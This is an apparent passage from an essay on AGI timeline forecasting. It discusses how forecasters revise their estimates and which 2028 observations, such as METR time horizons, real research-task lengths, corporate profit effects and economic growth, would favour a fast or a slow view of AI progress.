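Revisions of a year or two are weak evidence of who is right. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from Planned Obsolescence, reports that its writer's January forecast of METR's time horizon looked too cautious by early March. Forecasters who change their minds this often are paying attention, but their latest date is not much more reliable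 than the one before.

### What to watch by the end of 2028

An observation helps settle the argument only if the two sides expect different things. Suppose Kokotajlo's milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 under the fast view and a 10% chance under the slow view. For someone who now finds the two views equally likely, its arrival by then would raise the probability of the fast view to 86% (odds of 6:1). Its absence would lower that probability only to 31%, because even under the fast view there was a 40% chance that the milestone would come later.

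Another test is METR's horizon at 80% success, which stood at 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. The panel's median superforecaster expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, it would pass 8 hours within half a year and reach about three months of full-time work by the end of 2028. Reaching 8 hours is therefore now too easy to count as support for the fast view, but missing it would be strong evidence of a stall. RAND suggests that planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

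Work outside the benchmarks would be a better guide to the later steps. These results would be informative by the end of 2028:

| Observation | Favours a stall | Favours continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time (about 17 minutes in October 2026) | Still under an hour | A working day or more |
| Tasks that need judgment, such as designing a new test of AI | Experts still reject most of the results | Experts use the results in their own work |
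| Share of companies reporting an effect on operating profit (37% in 2026) | Little change, although more of them use agents | A clear rise, with larger effects |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth slows and investors cut spending on data centres | Revenue covers a growing share of the spending |

The thresholds are judgments, not derived from any established method. A forecaster who wants to use them should write down now how likely each result would be under each view, because almost any result can seem to fit afterwards.

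A year with little visible progress would not prove much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some abilities have appeared suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. Several of these tests would also be unreliable if governments or companies stopped training for a year, because a missed milestone would then be evidence about politics and only weak evidence about whether the methods work.

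Economic growth is the outcome that matters most for transformation, but it will be one of the least informative measures in 2028. The economists in Karger's survey expected American growth of 3.3% a year around 2030 if AI progress was rapid, and 2.5% overall. An ordinary recession or recovery could easily hide that difference of 0.8 percentage points.
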